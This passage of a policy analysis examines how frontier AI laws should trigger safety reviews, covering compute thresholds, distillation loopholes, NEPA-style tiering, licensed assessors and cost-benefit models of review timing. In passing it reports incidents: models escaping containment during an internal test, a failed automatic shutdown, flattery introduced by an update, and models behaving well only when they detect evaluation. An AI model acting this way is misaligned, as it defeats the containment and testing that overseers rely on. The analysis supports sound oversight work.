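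When a company builds on another firm's weights, a law can set a separate threshold for the added training, as the EU does with its one-third rule. The final version of SB 1047 set this threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, but applied it only if the original model was already covered. If one firm had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another had added the same amount, the original model would not have been covered. The combined model would have been covered only if the two firms' operations were added together under the main threshold.

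Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A developer could train a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, use it only internally, and sell a student trained with 2 × 10^25. The teacher would need no release report because the developer never deploys it to outsiders. The student's own training is below the 10^26 threshold, so it would need no report either, unless the law also counts the teacher's training. The company would still have some general duties as a frontier developer, but it could sell much of its best model's ability without publishing a report on either model.

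Counting all of the teacher's training, as Casper and colleagues recommend, closes this gap but goes too far in some cases. If a developer distilled the same teacher into twenty small models for phones, all twenty would count as frontier models, even if some could do little more than summarise messages. A better rule would require a short set of dangerous-capability tests for any student of a covered teacher, and a full review only if the results were worrying.

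None of these arrangements proves that a developer is trying to escape the law. Anthropic released capable models below 10^26 operations while asking legislators to lower the threshold, which a company hiding from review would be unlikely to do. A company that builds a genuinely smaller model to stay under the limit is also complying with the law, whereas evasion means dividing work that belongs together. A regulator should treat the divided work as one project whatever the motive, and use proof of intent only to decide the penalty.

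### A base model and its reinforcement learning

Take the base model from the compute example, which needed 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer later adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning:

9.6 × 10^25 + 10^25 = 1.06 × 10^26

Neither stage reaches 10^26 on its own, but together they cross it 40 percent of the way through the reinforcement learning. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, the developer would therefore have to submit a report by the time it released the finished model. The independent utility test matters for a duty that applies earlier, such as notice before the main run.

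The reinforcement learning cannot happen without a base model, so the test is whether the developer would have trained the base model anyway. If it planned from the start to sell an agent, bought the training tasks in advance and reserved chips for both stages, the base model is like the logging road. Few customers want a raw text predictor, so training the base model alone would make little business sense. In that case, the developer should have given notice of the combined total before starting.

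The answer changes if the developer had published the base model for researchers and sold access to it for eight months before somebody invented a new training method. The base model was useful by itself, and nobody could have included the later work in a forecast. The developer should then have to give notice before the reinforcement learning begins, but should face no penalty for not giving it earlier.

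The operations are identical in both versions, so a regulator would need the budget, product plan and contract dates to tell them apart. Since developers of frontier models normally plan some post-training, a law could presume that any post-training done within a year of the main run belongs to the same project. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence from before the run.

### Rules against splitting

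Drafters have several ways to prevent segmentation, each with a cost for developers who are not trying to avoid anything.

| Rule | Cost to an honest developer | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Add up compute from every stage | Repeated small updates can make an old model a frontier model | Chip records for each stage |
| Include affiliates and contractors | The developer must collect figures from other companies | Ownership records, contracts and bills |
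| Record each model's lineage | Low for its own models, higher for downloaded ones with poor documentation | Training logs, copies of weights, and lists of teachers and generated data |
| Look back over earlier work | Old work may count towards a project it was not meant for | Dated logs and release records |
| Disregard steps taken to avoid review | Uncertainty about ordinary business choices | Internal plans, messages and staff testimony |

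Counting cumulative compute is the simplest of these rules, but it can trigger a review for a company that never does a large run. If a firm starts with a model trained on 4 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^24 every month, the total reaches 10^26 after a year. Short tests at that point would be a fairer first step than a full review.

A regulator can estimate a contractor's share from its computing bill, even if the contractor doesn't keep good records. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed assumed earlier, a $20 million bill corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The developer could include the same estimate in the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose.

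A lineage record would list the weights a model started from, any teacher models, the source of its generated data, and the company responsible for each stage. Investigators can often recognise a fine-tuned model by comparing its weights with the original's. A distilled model may have been trained from scratch, so its weights may not resemble the teacher's. The regulator would then have to rely on data records and logs of requests to the teacher.

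A company can avoid review under any fixed look-back period by waiting for it to expire. Casper and colleagues suggest six months for a developer's own open releases, which is a long wait for an AI company because competitors could use the published weights in the meantime. There is little reason to limit the look-back period for weights that the developer keeps private, because it knows exactly how it made them.

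An anti-avoidance clause covers arrangements that the drafters did not foresee. Under the one in US merger rules, officials ignore any device used to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. Wollmann's appendix cites the ban on manipulating deal values as a reason to doubt that companies would price deals just under the limit. The evidence on CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that many do, probably because it is hard to prove why a price is $49 million and not $51 million. It would be just as hard to prove why a training run stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

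Such a clause therefore works best as a backstop to specific rules on compute, affiliates and lineage. The regulator could reduce uncertainty for honest developers by offering advance rulings. A company would describe its planned arrangement, and if the regulator did not object within 30 days, the company could proceed on that basis as long as its description was accurate.

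## Reviewing the developer as well as the model

Much of what a reviewer needs to examine may stay the same from one model to the next, including the company's protection against theft, its monitoring of AI agents and its procedure for halting a training run. Reviewing these measures again for each release wastes time, but a review confined to one model may leave them out. Agencies working under NEPA handle similar repetition through programmatic review, in which one assessment covers a whole programme and later, narrower reviews rely on it.

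### One general statement and many specific ones

Lawyers call this reliance "tiering". A programmatic impact statement covers the choices common to a programme, such as which areas to open and what rules every project must follow. Each later review deals only with issues specific to its site. In *Kleppe*, the Sierra Club wanted a general statement of this kind for coal mining.

In 2012 the Bureau of Land Management finished a broad environmental review of solar power on federal land in six southwestern states, and identified 17 zones for development. When companies proposed three plants in one of these zones, in Nevada, the Interior Department reported that it had reviewed them in under ten months, less than half the time it took to review projects one by one.

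In 2023 Congress amended NEPA to limit how long an agency may rely on a programmatic analysis without checking it again. The limit is five years, or less if substantial new circumstances or information bear on how serious the harm would be. After five years, the agency must re-examine the analysis and its assumptions before relying on it. The rule applies only if the programmatic analysis was open to challenge in court.

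Five years is far too long for AI. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of almost 8,000 in five years. Still, the exception for new information is worth copying, as is the condition that somebody could challenge the general document before others relied on it.

Tiering is known to fail when an agency postpones a question in the general statement because project details are not yet available, then treats the question as settled in the specific one. In *Kern v. Bureau of Land Management* (2002), the Bureau's general statement for an Oregon district did not analyse how logging might spread a root disease that kills Port Orford cedars, and the Bureau relied on that statement in its later assessment of timber sales. The Ninth Circuit found both documents inadequate. Guidance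 on programmatic reviews from CEQ (2014), since withdrawn, had a separate part on deferred issues in later reviews.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. It might promise in its safety framework to choose biology tests suited to each model, then write in a model's report that it had tested the model according to the framework. A reader of both documents would still not know whether the tests were hard enough.

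### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers, whatever the properties of their models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

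Many of the risks they describe do not come from a single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the body meant to catch such problems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a company might have a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. A reviewer who examined each model alone could find both acceptable.

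Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" because a widely used system needs continuous monitoring.

The Hugging Face incident in 2026 supports this part of their case. OpenAI's models broke out during an internal test, so the failure was in the company's containment as well as the models' behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught the problem. Apollo does evaluations inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right about the limits of a release test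 here.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that definitions of models age quickly. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. They think it almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. The companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a developer would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, so nobody would have to decide whether a version was "new". They reject a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities, partly because it would give companies a reason not to look for them.

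This only partly solves the problem of definition. Between regular reports, a developer might also have to disclose any "major decision" likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. The developer would be the first to judge which decisions are major. Whether a decision is major bears more directly on the danger than whether a model is new, but it is not much easier to judge.

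### Small firms and unknown ones

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its costs among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so an attempt would probably be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection about small firms. If dangerous abilities became cheap to develop, models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons, and a $1 billion threshold would miss most of the companies making those models. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, and that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

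Regulators may also fail to identify a company that the law covers. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion in March and plans to spend half of it by December. The sample wording would cover it at once, because planned spending counts. But a private company publishes no accounts, and the regulator might not know it existed until it released a product. A duty to give notice of large training runs would help, and so would reports from data centre operators, because a new developer has to get its computing power somewhere. A law aimed at companies may therefore still need a trigger based on training to find them.

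### Existing laws with two tiers

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a sensible intermediate step could be to use a model's training compute to identify a company and then regulate that company's work as a whole. California, the EU and the drafters of the FRONTIER Act have all done something similar, with a safety framework for the company and a report for each model.

| Rules | Framework for the company | Report for each model |
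|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers review it yearly and publish a justification within 30 days of a material change | Due by deployment |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories assess it at least every 12 months and send each update to the AI Office within five business days | Due by placement on the market, with a short extension |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers review it yearly and publish a justification within 30 days of a material change | Due by deployment |

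The framework works much like a programmatic statement. It sets out the danger thresholds, the assessment methods and the response to a bad result, and the model report can refer to it. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it at any time, so a reader of the model report needs to know which promises have changed.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers explain these changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven of those developers. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of a promise, or what the developer must do after a bad test. Zhu then assessed whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the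 commitment had changed and in which direction.

Eight of the revisions came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which developers left out 118 altogether. For another 134 they named the commitment or its general type but did not explain what had changed. On the strict measure, the share of silent changes is:

(118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64 percent

If the vague mentions count as disclosure, the share falls to 30 percent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

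Of 306 changes to existing commitments across the twelve framework revisions, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict measure, developers did not mention 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, dropped the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

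The numbers are somewhat uncertain because no second person coded the changes independently. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Claude models also ran the reliability checks, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disputes. The coders disagreed most about whether a mention was clear or vague, so the 64 percent figure is less reliable than the 30 percent one. Different models still found far more weakened commitments than strengthened ones. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and changelog writers may simply be more interested in what they have added.

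A loosened framework affects every model the developer later reviews under it. SB 53 requires a justification for a material change, and the EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy both with a general description. The share of silent changes was slightly higher in revisions made after SB 53 took effect, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

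Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions. For the revision that Zhu traced, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the accompanying prose left out two. A law could require both the list and the marked-up copy, because the copy shows what changed but not which edits matter.

The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit needs the same addition. An auditor who works only from the current text would accept a weakened promise as the standard, and could report that a company had fully complied even though it had become less careful.

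### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill goes beyond checking compliance for very large frontier developers, the top spending tier. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce. The deadline would be 90 days after the developer first reaches that tier or a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor able to take on the work, whichever is later.

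To get a licence, an assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must also submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must withdraw the licence if models the assessor has verified turn out to have inadequate protections, unless the assessor had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. The threat of losing its licence gives an assessor a reason not to be lenient towards the company paying it.

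The assessor examines whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for internal use. The developer must give the assessor unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is difficult to apply because a technical assessor has to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic.

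The assessor decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. If it sent a report on 1 March, the next steps would be as follows.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The developer tells the assessor how it will fix any faults | 15 March |
| The assessor gives its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate | 22 March |
| The developer sends the Under Secretary its response with that opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report | 31 March |

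The Under Secretary gets the original report on 1 March, at the same time as the developer, so the company cannot soften it first.

The calendar triggers the assessment here. The next one is due by September even if the developer has released nothing since March, so it cannot delay a review by keeping a model for its own staff. A calendar also works better than a single dated event for risks that grow gradually, such as increasing reliance on AI agents.

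Its weakness is that a model can change the day after a report. The bill therefore requires the assessor to file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new information, new abilities or changes to a model have made an earlier finding invalid. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a substantial modification. But the bill's rules on assessors do not require the developer to tell its assessor about an upcoming launch. An added sentence could require, say, 30 days' notice.

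If the assessor finds that inadequate protections pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model. The 72 hours run from the assessor's conclusion, so an assessor that spent three weeks deciding would still meet the deadline.

The bill also protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most organisations might refuse the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But the immunity covers ordinary carelessness, so the threat of losing the licence matters more. That threat is only credible if there are enough other assessors to replace one that fails, and nobody yet knows whether there will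 be.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic already publishes reports that cover its models as a group. METR reviewed two of them in 2026. The first, from February, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. On 8 May, METR published its review of that report's section on automated research. By then, selected outsiders had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for a month.

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the report's cutoff date. A warning after that long is useful for judging the company's methods, but may come too late to affect how staff use the models.

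METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. A shared window makes the companies easier to compare. If the companies do not control the dates, it also stops them from choosing a time when their most worrying models are not in use.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside reviewers can work faster if they already work inside the developer. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers would get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place in the largest banks.

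The October terms improved on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic gave up the veto and agreed to redact only information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

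Even narrow categories of permitted redaction can remove much of a report. Anthropic made heavy cuts to METR's November assessment, saying the information could help other developers move faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could read the full version of an assessor's report on request, a right that METR's readers do not have.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and each has a limited task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the interpretability company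 Goodfire will study models' internal activity.

Critics think this is less than OpenAI promised. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had pledged "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the pledge. He quotes Apollo as saying that it may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers only that the company had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

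These arrangements still give outsiders access that few laws now guarantee, such as the use of unreleased checkpoints and conversations with the staff who trained them. Their main defect is that they are voluntary. Each company chose its assessors and can decline to renew the terms, and a developer with worse safeguards need not invite anyone.

### Eight versions in a year

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer releases eight versions of its model in a year. A full review takes 240 days of assessors' work, with 150 spent on the company's security, monitoring and governance and 90 on the model. A short model review, with standard tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, takes 20 days.

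| Plan | Work on the company | Work on the models | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight full reviews | 8 × 150 | 8 × 90 | 1,920 |
| Two company reviews and eight short model reviews | 2 × 150 | 8 × 20 | 460 |
| The same, but two versions need a full review | 4 × 150 | 6 × 20 + 2 × 90 | 900 |

Two company reviews with short model reviews take about a quarter of the work of eight full reviews. Each version that needs a full review adds 220 days of work, so the saving disappears only when seven of the eight versions need one. This plan also fits the release schedule better. A team of six would need eight weeks for each full review, but a new version arrives every six and a half weeks, so a team that fully reviewed every version would fall further behind with each release.

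A short review is only safe while the last company review remains accurate. The following events should therefore still force a full one:

- The short tests find that a dangerous ability has passed a fixed limit, or has risen sharply since the last version that had a full review.
- Staff or customers are about to give the model a new kind of power, such as permission to change training code without approval.
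- The developer plans to publish the weights.
- The developer has used a training method that the last full review did not cover.
- An incident or new evidence shows that an important safeguard does not work, as when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026.
- The developer weakens a commitment in its framework on which the model reviews rely.

The developer should finish the review before making a planned change. After an incident, the developer should restrict the model first and then review it. Assessors could reuse any part of a recent company review that the event had not affected, which would reduce the work below the 240 days assumed here.

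The law should also set an expiry date for company reviews. A model review could rely on a company review for six months, after which assessors would have to check the company's controls again. To avoid the failure in *Kern*, assessors would list the questions each company review left open, and the developer could not release a version of a model until assessors had answered the questions that applied to that version in its model review.

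## Comparing the triggers on the same cases

Collingridge's dilemma applies to every trigger, because a review can come too early to find the problem or too late to prevent the harm. Each trigger therefore needs separate answers on whether the review would happen in time and whether it would find the problem.

### Five cases and six kinds of review

The table assumes that a law required each review and that the developer finished it just before the event. Internal use begins with a model's first privileged task. Outside modification means opening a fine-tuning service or publishing the weights. In the hypothetical open-weights case, someone downloads a model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

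In each cell, the answer before the semicolon shows whether the review would have come before the harm or exposure, and the answer after it shows whether reviewers could plausibly have found the problem. "No event" means nothing in the case would have triggered that review.

| Case | Before training | Internal use | Release | Outside modification | Update | Six-monthly company review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
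| OpenAI research model | Yes; partly | No; possibly | No; possibly | No event | No event | Depends on date; partly |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes; unlikely | Yes; partly | Only for outsiders; yes | No event | No event | Depends on date; possibly |
| UK test incident | Yes; unlikely | Probably; possibly | No; yes | No event | No event | Depends on date; possibly |
| GPT-4o update | Yes; no | Yes; no | Yes; no | Yes; no | Yes; yes | Depends on date; partly |
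| Open weights | Yes; unlikely | Yes; possibly | Yes; possibly | Yes; yes | No event | Depends on date; possibly |

Only a review triggered by the update could have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because every earlier review would have examined a model that did not yet have this flaw. Even that review would have needed to include a test for flattery, which OpenAI did not include in its own launch tests.

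The research model shows how reviews that rely on documents can miss problems. OpenAI already had a safety case for the system. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a report by an Indian news agency, quotes the company as saying that this safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Outside reviewers who read that assumption would still have needed to probe the network to learn that it was false. The table says "partly" because a drill could have exposed the failed shutdown.

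According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview had a successful alignment review before staff received the first early version for internal use on 24 February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour review process and notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. A review at release, six weeks after internal use began, could have used the record of those incidents, but it would have come too late to protect Anthropic's own systems.

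A six-monthly company review would come at the right time for a problem like this only by chance. If its date were random, it would have had a 23 percent chance (42 days out of 182) of falling between the first staff use of Mythos Preview and the limited release. Six-monthly reviews are better suited to faults that last for years, such as a shutdown procedure that nobody has practised.

People know about the four real cases only because someone noticed and published the problem, so the cases are not a fair sample of failures. They can show which problems a trigger would miss, but not how often it would succeed.

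### Putting a value on each review

A simple formula combines timing and detection with cost:

Net value = P × L × q × r − D

P is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and L is the loss if nobody deals with it. Reviewers find the flaw with probability q, and the developer can then still avoid a share r of the loss. D is the cost of the review and any delay it causes.

The inputs below are illustrative, not estimates. If P is 2 percent and L is $50 billion, the expected loss without a review is $1 billion.

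| Review | q | r | D | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.15 | 1.0 | $60 million | $90 million |
| Internal use | 0.60 | 0.9 | $100 million | $440 million |
| Release | 0.75 | 0.6 | $150 million | $300 million |
| Internal use plus release, with independent errors | – | – | $250 million | $470 million |

The chance of finding a flaw rises at each stage because reviewers have more to test, but the avoidable share falls because more people are already using the model. The figure for detection before training is low because, as Belfield observes, people often learn what an AI system can do only after training or even deployment. A single review has the highest value when internal use triggers it.

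To calculate the combined value, start with the $540 million of loss that the internal review avoids. That review misses 40 percent of serious flaws. If the reviews err independently, the release review finds three quarters of those, in time to avoid 60 percent of the loss:

$1,000 million × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.6 = $180 million

The two reviews together avoid $720 million and cost $250 million. Adding the release review therefore increases the net value by only $30 million.

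### What would change the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as before. All values are in millions of dollars.

| Assumption changed | Internal use alone | Release alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 300 | 470 |
| Avoidable share at release rises to 0.85 | 440 | 488 | 545 |
| Detection at internal use falls to 0.40 | 260 | 300 | 380 |
| Detection at release falls to 0.50 | 440 | 150 | 410 |
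| Cost at release rises to $490 million | 440 | −40 | 130 |
| Chance of a flaw falls to 1 percent | 170 | 75 | 110 |
| Loss rises to $1 trillion | 10,700 | 8,850 | 14,150 |

A release trigger alone does better than an internal-use trigger alone when about 79 percent or more of the loss is still avoidable at release. This could happen if staff had barely used the model before launch, or had used it only in isolation.

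Release also becomes the better trigger if reviewers at internal use have less than a 44 percent chance of finding the flaw, which could easily be the case in a 24-hour review. OpenAI concluded from its limited internal use of a long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

The 75 percent chance of finding a flaw at release may also be too high. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still receive inconsistent access and have only days to do their work. If their chance of finding a flaw is only 50 percent, a company that already reviews internal use would lose money by adding a release review.

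The $150 million cost at release equals about nine days of lost sales for the earlier example's company with $60 billion in revenue. A 30-day wait would cost that company $490 million, and the release review would no longer be worth its cost. But society loses less than the company does, and some reviews need not cause any delay. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a training run can be evaluated while it is under way.

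The formula assumes that developers act on everything reviewers find, although most review laws do not require them to. If they acted on only half the findings, the values would be the same as in the row with a 1 percent chance of a flaw.

When the possible loss is very large, the costs hardly matter. If the loss could reach $1 trillion, the release review adds about $3.5 billion in value even after the internal review.

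Review before training never ranks first in these examples, and adding it to the other two reviews would cost $60 million while avoiding only another $42 million in losses. But these figures are averages, and in cases like the OpenAI research model, the harm happens during training, so later reviews cannot prevent any of it. A narrow review of security and shutdown would find such problems more often than the 15 percent average and could cost much less than $60 million.

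For open-weight models, the exact deadline matters more than the formula's average for release suggests. If staff use has caused no harm, a review finished just before publication could still avoid nearly all the loss, and with a 75 percent chance of detection it would be worth about $600 million. A review finished just after publication would cost $150 million and avoid almost nothing.

### When both reviews miss the same flaw

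The independence assumption is probably too optimistic. A company may use the same tests at both stages, or hire the same evaluators. A flaw that the internal review missed may also be harder than average to find.

In the worst case for a second review, the flaws found at release include every flaw that the internal review would find. The release review then adds only the difference between 75 and 60 percent:

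$1,000 million × 0.15 × 0.6 = $90 million

The total avoided loss falls to $630 million, and the combined net value falls from $470 million to $380 million, which is less than the $440 million from internal use alone. The release review is worth adding only if it finds at least 62.5 percent of the flaws that the internal review missed.

Two sets of evaluators may make the same error for several reasons, one being that a model may behave well whenever it detects an evaluation, so both see the same good behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that such evidence can still be informative, but that evaluators should limit their claims about deployment to what the test conditions support.

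A second review is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. Reviewers at release could examine logs from months of staff use instead of repeating the first tests. With Mythos Preview, for example, monitoring revealed behaviour that the earlier review had missed.

### The economics of irreversible decisions

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the related question of when to delay an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas. Their work and a paper by Claude Henry in the same year introduced "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and waiting brings a chance to learn more.

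Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights today for a benefit of $1.2 billion. As before, there is a 2 percent chance of a flaw that would cause a $50 billion loss. Publishing now has an expected value of:

$1.2 billion − 0.02 × $50 billion = $200 million

Waiting six months reduces the benefit to $1.1 billion. If nobody learned anything in that time, waiting would be worth only $100 million, and the developer should publish now. But suppose the developer hosts the model during those months and has a 60 percent chance of discovering the flaw if it exists. It would then cancel publication in 1.2 percent of cases and publish a flawed model in 0.8 percent:

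0.988 × $1.1 billion − 0.008 × $50 billion ≈ $687 million

The quasi-option value is the difference between the expected value of waiting with learning and waiting without it, about $587 million. Publishing immediately has a positive expected value, but waiting is much better. The formula for reviews omits the possibility of gaining from waiting because it treats each review as a single event and assigns no value to information that arrives between reviews.

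However, Arrow and Fisher's original theory assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. Much of what people learn about an AI model comes from using it. A developer that withholds a model from use for six months may therefore learn little, and a delay without learning has no quasi-option value.

Partial use is often better than full release or no use at all. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some standard conclusions need changing when development can proceed by degrees. A developer can host a model before publishing its weights, or let 50 employees use it before 3,000 do.

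In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from both use and the passage of time. The firm in their model may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the best worst-case result comes from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the firm may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it keeps the option of stopping later, which also benefits society.

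Reviews could put this into practice by raising the cap in stages, from a few staff to wider internal use, then outside partners, then the public. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposed a similar gradual increase in exposure, with small early deployments providing part of the evidence. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reduce the technology's scale once it has grown, which fits published weights much better than a hosted model.

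*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when an AI company should pause to do safety research. Later research may be more productive because the company has better models to study, but a late pause cannot undo harm that has already happened. The review formula has the same trade-off, since q rises with time and r falls.

Gan separates the danger of operating a model from the danger of training a stronger one. The danger of operation builds up each month. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the chance of a catastrophe during four months of staff use is:

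1 − e^(−0.04) ≈ 3.9 percent

A release review comes after all of that exposure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the 1 percent figure as an example of a maximum permitted risk, not as a measurement of any current model.

In Gan's main scenario, a company that does safety research first and then follows its normal development path reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. This holds even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. These results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements about AI risk, so they are much less certain than they look. Gan also notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

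### Evidence from drug approvals

The best real-world test of review timing comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration has target dates for deciding on new drugs under a funding arrangement with Congress. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, a KFF Health News summary of a study led by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University.

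Carpenter's team examined 313 drugs that the agency approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months of the deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216.

These percentages represent only about 14 drugs in the first group and six or seven in the second. Drugs approved near a deadline may also have been harder to assess, so the comparison alone cannot prove that haste caused the problems. It also does not count the patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner. Still, the gap is large enough to take seriously when setting a deadline for AI reviewers.

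The formula treats detection and delay as separate inputs, but a shorter review can reduce both. Suppose halving the time for a release review cuts its cost from $150 million to $75 million. The shorter review is better only if the chance of finding a serious flaw, originally 75 percent, stays above 62.5 percent. At 60 percent, the review's net value to society would be $285 million instead of $300 million, even though the company would save $75 million.
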